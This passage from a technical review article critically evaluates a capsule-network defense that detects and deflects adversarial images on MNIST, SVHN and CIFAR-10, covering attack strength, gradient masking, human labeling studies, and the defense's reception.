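Tramèr and colleagues studied the opposite failure, in which the image's class changes but the network's prediction doesn't. For a given MNIST digit, their algorithm finds the most similar image of another class, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and alters the digit to look more like it within the bound. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people then labeled the altered digits, mixed with unaltered ones. With a bound of 0.4 (pixel values range from 0 to 1), at least 70% of the labelers agreed on a new class for 37% of the automatic images and 88% of the handmade ones.

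These images exposed errors in networks that had scored as very robust on standard tests. One network had a mathematical proof that at least 87% of its answers on the test set would stay correct under any change of up to 0.4. The proof was valid, but it assumed the original labels were correct. On the handmade images, the network's answers matched people's only 12% of the time.

This supports the first step of the deflection argument, because a network that never changes its answer within the bound will be wrong whenever the picture's class really has changed. It also weakens the idea that a network which models how each class looks will automatically classify images as people do. In 2018 Schott and colleagues built such a classifier for MNIST. It tries to generate the input from each class, then picks a class from the results. On the automatic images at the 0.4 bound whose class had changed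 for people, it agreed with them only 18% of the time, compared with 51% for an ordinary undefended network.

The capsule network might make the same kind of error. The human study didn't test for this, because its attacked images were all ones the network had already classified as the target class. Images that had come to look like an 8 but that the network still classified as a 0 counted as failed attacks, and nobody labeled them.

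### When people and the network agree but are both wrong

Suppose a mapping company uses a classifier to read house numbers from photographs, and an attacker alters a photograph of number 2 so that it looks like a 7. The classifier labels it a 7, as would anyone who looked at it. By the definition in step 1, the image isn't adversarial, but the map is now wrong because the house is still number 2. The definition depends on what people see in the altered image, which isn't always what the system is meant to find out.

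Deflection still makes this attack easier to notice. With an ordinary adversarial example, the file looks like a 2, and a person checking it sees nothing unusual. After deflection it looks like a 7, so anyone who knows the street or has the original photograph can see that the image has changed. The attacker also gains little over submitting a photograph of a real 7. Frosst made a similar point in the Montréal talk about the common worry that attackers will alter stop signs to confuse self-driving cars: "you could just take the stop sign down". No classifier can prevent that, and it seems unfair to count it as a classifier failure. But an attacker who only wants the wrong number on the map, and doesn't care who notices later, has succeeded either way.

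For some tasks, people can't determine the correct label from the image alone. Whether a mole is cancerous depends on its tissue, and a biopsy can show that everyone who judged it from a photograph was wrong. If an attack makes a harmless mole look dangerous to both doctors and the network, their agreement doesn't make the diagnosis correct. This is less of a problem for house digits and CIFAR-10 objects, because people's labels were the standard from the start.

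Attacks are harder to classify when people can't agree on what the image shows. *Adversarial examples for generative models* (2017) describes 12 altered SVHN images with 0 as the target class. Two looked like zeros, and another two looked like either the original digit or a zero, depending on whether the viewer focused on the light or the dark areas. Such images may be common: in the study by Bartoldson and colleagues, 61% of the invalid images were ambiguous rather than clear pictures of another class. If a network confidently answers 0 for an ambiguous image, people neither confirm nor contradict the answer, so the attack is neither deflected nor clearly adversarial. The detectors should flag such an image.

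## Whether the attacks used to test it were strong enough

The undetected rate of 28.9% on CIFAR-10 comes from a single attack, CC-PGD, and a better attack would raise it. Carlini and colleagues call robustness "a negative goal", because a defense works only if no attack gets past it. Researchers can gather evidence of robustness only by trying hard to break the defense and failing, so the reliability of the preprint's figures depends on how hard Qin and colleagues tried to break theirs.

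### The checks in the preprint

The 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues includes a checklist for such tests. Doubling the number of steps should not make an attack succeed more often, but enlarging the perturbation bound should. With a large enough bound, every attack should succeed, since the attacker can then replace the whole picture. White-box attacks should succeed more often than black-box ones. The defender should also try at least one attack that uses no gradients, to check for gradient masking.

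Qin and colleagues did a fair amount to check that their attacks were strong enough. They designed one attack, CC-PGD, for their own defense. It alternates between two steps, which worked slightly better than combining everything in one loss. Their attacks leveled off by 200 steps and always succeeded above a bound of 50/255. Their white-box attacks also succeeded more often than their black-box attacks on both datasets.

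These checks rule out gross failures, but a bound of 50/255 is about six times the 8/255 used on CIFAR-10, so results at the larger bound are little evidence of how well the attacks work at the smaller one. An attack can also stop improving because it is stuck, even when a stronger attack would succeed.

CW, which searches for the smallest change that works, succeeded on only 78.0% of CIFAR-10 images, which looks too low by the standards of the checklist. An attack with no limit on the size of the change should reach 100%, as EAD did on the same network, and Carlini and colleagues treat a lower figure as a sign that someone has applied the attack incorrectly. Unless Qin and colleagues capped the size of CW's changes, they probably ran it with poor settings, which would make its low undetected rate of 4.6% weaker evidence for the defence than it seems.

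### A loss term that measures the wrong thing

CC-PGD has a term for each detector, but Qin and colleagues set the weight for the Local Best Detector to zero because raising it weakened the attack. The term may have done so because it pushes up the average reconstruction error of the nine losing capsules, when only the smallest of those errors matters. The detector flags an image if any losing capsule reconstructs it better than the winning capsule does.

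The earlier example of a 4 that PGD turns into a 3 shows the difference. The winner's error is 10 and the losing errors average 11.7, which looks safe. The detector fires anyway, because capsule 4 has an error of 9. An attacker who raised capsule 5's error from 16 to 30 would improve the average a lot and still get caught. A term that follows the detector would be

max( 0, ‖r(v_win) − x′‖₂ − min_{j≠win} ‖r(v_j) − x′‖₂ )

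This loss is zero when the detector does not flag the input. Otherwise, its gradient depends only on the winning capsule and its closest rival. Nobody seems to have tried it on this network. It would be a natural first test, since the Local Best Detector held up better against CC-PGD than the Cycle-Consistency Detector did.

Using targeted attacks also favors the defense. An attacker who would accept any wrong answer can try all nine target classes and keep any attempt that goes undetected. If each attempt had an independent 28.9% chance, about 95% of images would have at least one undetected attack. The real figure would be lower because some images are easier to attack than others, so the attempts aren't independent, but it would probably still be well above 28.9%.

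### Thirteen broken defenses

Within days of the preprint, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues showed in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) how often defenders' own attacks miss weaknesses. They broke all thirteen defenses they examined, which came from three leading machine-learning conferences. The designers of almost all thirteen had already tried attacks tailored to their defense. Such testing was normal by 2020, though almost no defense had undergone it in 2017. The new attacks needed no new techniques and were consistently simpler than the ones the designers had tried.

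One recurring fault was a loss function that is a poor proxy for success, so an attack could reach the best possible loss and still fail to get past the defense. The averaged term in CC-PGD fits this description.

The thirteen included the drift test of Roth and colleagues, one of the preprint's comparison methods, but not the preprint itself. Hosseini and colleagues had already broken the drift test. Tramèr and colleagues worked out why ordinary attacks fail against it. PGD makes the network far more confident than it is on real images, and CW stops so close to the boundary between two classes that a little noise changes the predicted class. The test detects both, so they altered each image until its scores matched those of a real image of another class, much as Hosseini and colleagues had done. The version of the test with one source of noise caught 17% of these attacks. When they also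 averaged over the noise while altering the images, it caught none.

That method would not transfer directly to the capsule network. If an attacker copied the capsule outputs of a genuine 8, the network would reconstruct that 8, which would be a poor match for the attacked image. The reconstruction error compares the network's output with the pixels of the actual input, which the drift test never did. This is an advantage of the design, but it only means that an attacker needs a different method.

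Tramèr and colleagues also explain why the preprint's black-box results are weak evidence. A substitute network with the same architecture can differ greatly from the real network internally if its training started from different random values. Even the best attacks transferred from a substitute typically succeed less than half the time. A black-box attacker can instead query the real network repeatedly and adjust the image based on its outputs. Methods that use only the final label can do as well as gradient-based ones if they run for long enough.

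### Does the network mask its gradients?

White-box PGD made the capsule network output the target class on only 49.3% of CIFAR-10 images, although Qin and colleagues had not used adversarial training. The same attack almost always succeeds against ordinary networks. Either the capsule network is unusually robust for a network trained this way, or its gradients don't help the attacker much.

The closest comparison is *Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks* by Gu, Wu and Tresp (2021). They built a capsule network with several rounds of routing on top of ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network. It classified 92.8% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, and their perturbation bound of 0.031 is almost exactly 8/255. They attacked it with ordinary PGD on the output capsules and with the Vote Attack, which works on the "votes", the predictions that lower capsules make for the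 class capsules. The Vote Attack takes a plain average of the votes and leaves routing out of the gradient calculation, though the network itself still uses routing.

| PGD attack on CIFAR-10 | Success rate, targeted (%) | Accuracy left by untargeted attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 99.97 | 0 |
| Capsule network, output capsules | 65.94 | 17.3 |
| Capsule network, votes | 75.35 | 4.83 |

In the middle row, a third of targeted attacks fail, but untargeted attacks leave only 17.3% of images correctly classified. A targeted success rate of 49.3% therefore doesn't mean that the preprint's network resists attack on half the images. In the bottom row, where the attack bypasses routing, much of the remaining resistance disappears. Gu and colleagues conjecture that routing obscures the gradients.

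However, routing probably can't explain the preprint's result. The preprint uses only one round of routing, which most likely weights all votes equally, so there is no selective weighting for the Vote Attack to bypass.

Another possible cause is the function that squashes a capsule's total input s. The slope of the output length is 2‖s‖ / (1 + ‖s‖²)², which peaks at about 0.65 but is only about 0.002 at an output length of 0.99, so a very confident capsule passes back almost no gradient. PGD ignores the overall size of the gradient, but the squashing also changes how much each class contributes to the gradient.

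Michels, Uelwer and colleagues (2019), in *On the Vulnerability of Capsule Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, avoided this problem by converting each output length p to arctanh(2p − 1), which equals log ‖s‖ and so undoes the squashing. On three of four datasets, CW needed smaller changes to fool capsule networks than to fool convolutional ones. On CIFAR-10 the changes had an average Euclidean length of 0.23 for capsule networks and 0.37 for convolutional ones. The boundary attack, which uses only the network's final answer, also needed smaller changes for capsule networks on the same three datasets. DeepFool, a gradient-based attack, needed larger changes for capsule networks on three datasets, about twice as large on SVHN. Michels and colleagues concluded that capsule networks are as easy to fool as convolutional ones. Marchisio, Nanfa and colleagues (2019), in *CapsAttacks*, had also fooled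 capsule networks with a black-box attack on pictures of traffic signs.

The preprint's network probably resists attacks partly because its gradients are hard to follow. This is inferred from the preprint's figures and from results on other capsule networks. White-box attacks beat black-box ones, and attack success rises to 100% as the allowed perturbation grows. Both results are evidence against this explanation, though partial gradient masking could produce the same pattern. A gradient-free attack on this network would help settle the question, but nobody appears to have published one, or any other attack on this exact model.

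### Attacks on reconstruction-based detection

Gu and colleagues also tested the Vote Attack on the single-threshold reconstruction detector that Frosst and colleagues introduced in 2018 and Qin and colleagues kept in 2019. They combined the Vote Attack with the Reconstructive Attack and ran it untargeted against the original capsule architecture, with the detector's false positive rate set at 5%. With PGD, the undetected rate rose from 57.8% to 67.1% on MNIST and from 78.2% to 86.1% on Fashion-MNIST. On SVHN, where the detector was already nearly useless, it rose from 94.7% to 96.8%.

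These results don't apply to the 2020 system, because the Local Best and Cycle-Consistency Detectors were not part of the test. But they show that the group's earlier defense-aware attack was not the strongest available. The same experiment also gives some independent support for deflection. In a random sample of SVHN images attacked with 0 as the target class, at a bound of only 12/255, some looked like zeros to the human eye. Others did not, especially those with large digits or thin strokes.

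It is doubtful that capsules themselves contribute much to robustness. After adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the capsule network of Gu and colleagues kept 43.65% accuracy under the Vote Attack, and ResNet-18 kept 43.91% under ordinary PGD. In a second 2021 paper, *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*, Gu, Tresp and Hu deliberately left out adversarial attacks, despite the title. They tested rotated and stretched digits, overlapping digits, and how meaningfully the capsules encode an image. A simple convolutional network that averages its features over the whole image classified 94.11% of the distorted digits correctly, against 79% for the capsule network, and routing made the capsule network worse. They found class-conditional reconstruction useful for encoding images and noted that it also works outside capsule networks.

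### What a robust detector would imply

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, offers a way to judge a detector's results without attacking it. Suppose a system classifies an image correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either gives the correct class or flags it. Tramèr proves that anyone could turn this system into a classifier that never rejects an image and is robust at ε/2:

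1. Run the system on the image. If it doesn't flag the image, use its answer.
2. If it does, search all images within ε/2 for one that the system doesn't flag, and use the answer for that one.

The search always finds an unflagged input, because the unaltered original lies within ε/2 and the system doesn't flag it. The input it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, and every unflagged answer within that distance is correct. The search would take far too long in practice, but it needs no extra training data. Tramèr therefore argues that a detection result should seem as surprising as the classification result it implies. Of 14 published detectors, 12 implied classifiers far better than the best known.

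Tramèr estimates the implied accuracy by subtracting the false positive rate, the rate of missed attacks and the error rate on clean images from 100%. For the preprint's system on CIFAR-10 this gives

100 − 5 − 28.9 − 7.4 = 58.7%

at a bound of 4/255. The best classifier of 2021 reached about 79% at that bound, so the preprint's result is modest and raises no alarm. But Tramèr's calculation gives 66% for the drift test, which raises no alarm either, and the drift test failed completely. The 58.7% is also generous to the capsule system, because it treats CC-PGD as the worst possible attack and counts only one target class per image.

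Even if we take the preprint's results at face value, adversarial training has since done better without a detector. Bartoldson and colleagues' network reached 73.71% robust accuracy at a bound of 8/255, twice the bound in Tramèr's comparison.

### Readable attacks on a weak defense

Qin and colleagues could reply that some undetected attacks don't count, because people also see the target class in the altered images. A later defense shows why this claim needs testing against stronger attacks. In August 2024 Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed *Ensemble everything everywhere*, which combines predictions from several layers of a network and several resolutions of the image. Attacks on it produced changes that people could recognize as the target class, which looked like good evidence of robustness. A few months later a group including Carlini and Tramèr found that the defense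 masked its gradients, and broke it with standard defense-aware methods.

The attacks that make a network look good in a human study may just be the easiest to find. Stronger attacks on the capsule network could therefore lower the share of deflected images as well as raise the undetected rate. The 69.7% from the SVHN study applies only to the attacks that Qin and colleagues ran, and another attack might leave the original digit recognizable.

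### Reception

The work never appeared at a conference, as far as the public record shows. Synced reported in November 2019 that a draft was available through the public reviews for ICLR 2020. The group also submitted it to ICML 2020 and, according to Qin's dissertation, to CVPR 2020.

Acceptance at ICLR 2020 wouldn't have shown that the defense worked. Ecosyste.ms' *Crawl and Visualize ICLR 2020 OpenReview Data* lists 2,594 submissions, of which the conference accepted 26.5%. A defense called k-Winners-Take-All tied for the highest average rating, with an 8 from all three reviewers. It keeps only the largest outputs of each layer, which is intended to disrupt the attacker's gradients. Tramèr and colleagues cut its accuracy under attack from 13.1% to zero, and that of an adversarially trained version from 50.0% to 0.16%.

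The press mostly repeated the group's own account. VentureBeat's *Google's AI detects adversarial attacks against image classifiers* describes the three detectors, and Synced's summary largely restates the abstract. The 2019 detection paper gave researchers a more definite target to attack, as the Vote Attack shows. Tramèr did not include the preprint among the 14 detectors. The group doesn't appear to have published a later paper developing deflection.

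### The evaluation debate since 2025

Some of the same researchers now doubt that the field can evaluate its newer problems. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025), Javier Rando, Jie Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr compare attacks on image classifiers with attacks on language models. With images, anyone can check whether an attack stayed within the 8/255 limit and changed the classifier's answer. With a chatbot, researchers first have to agree on what counts as a harmful reply and what the attacker may do, so two groups can test the same defense and measure different things. Rando and his colleagues note that progress was slow even on the well-defined image problem.

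That problem has become less well defined as defenses have improved. More than a quarter of the attacked images that still fooled Bartoldson and colleagues' network no longer clearly showed their original class. Measuring further progress at 8/255 will require people to look at the images, as Qin and colleagues had people do for SVHN.
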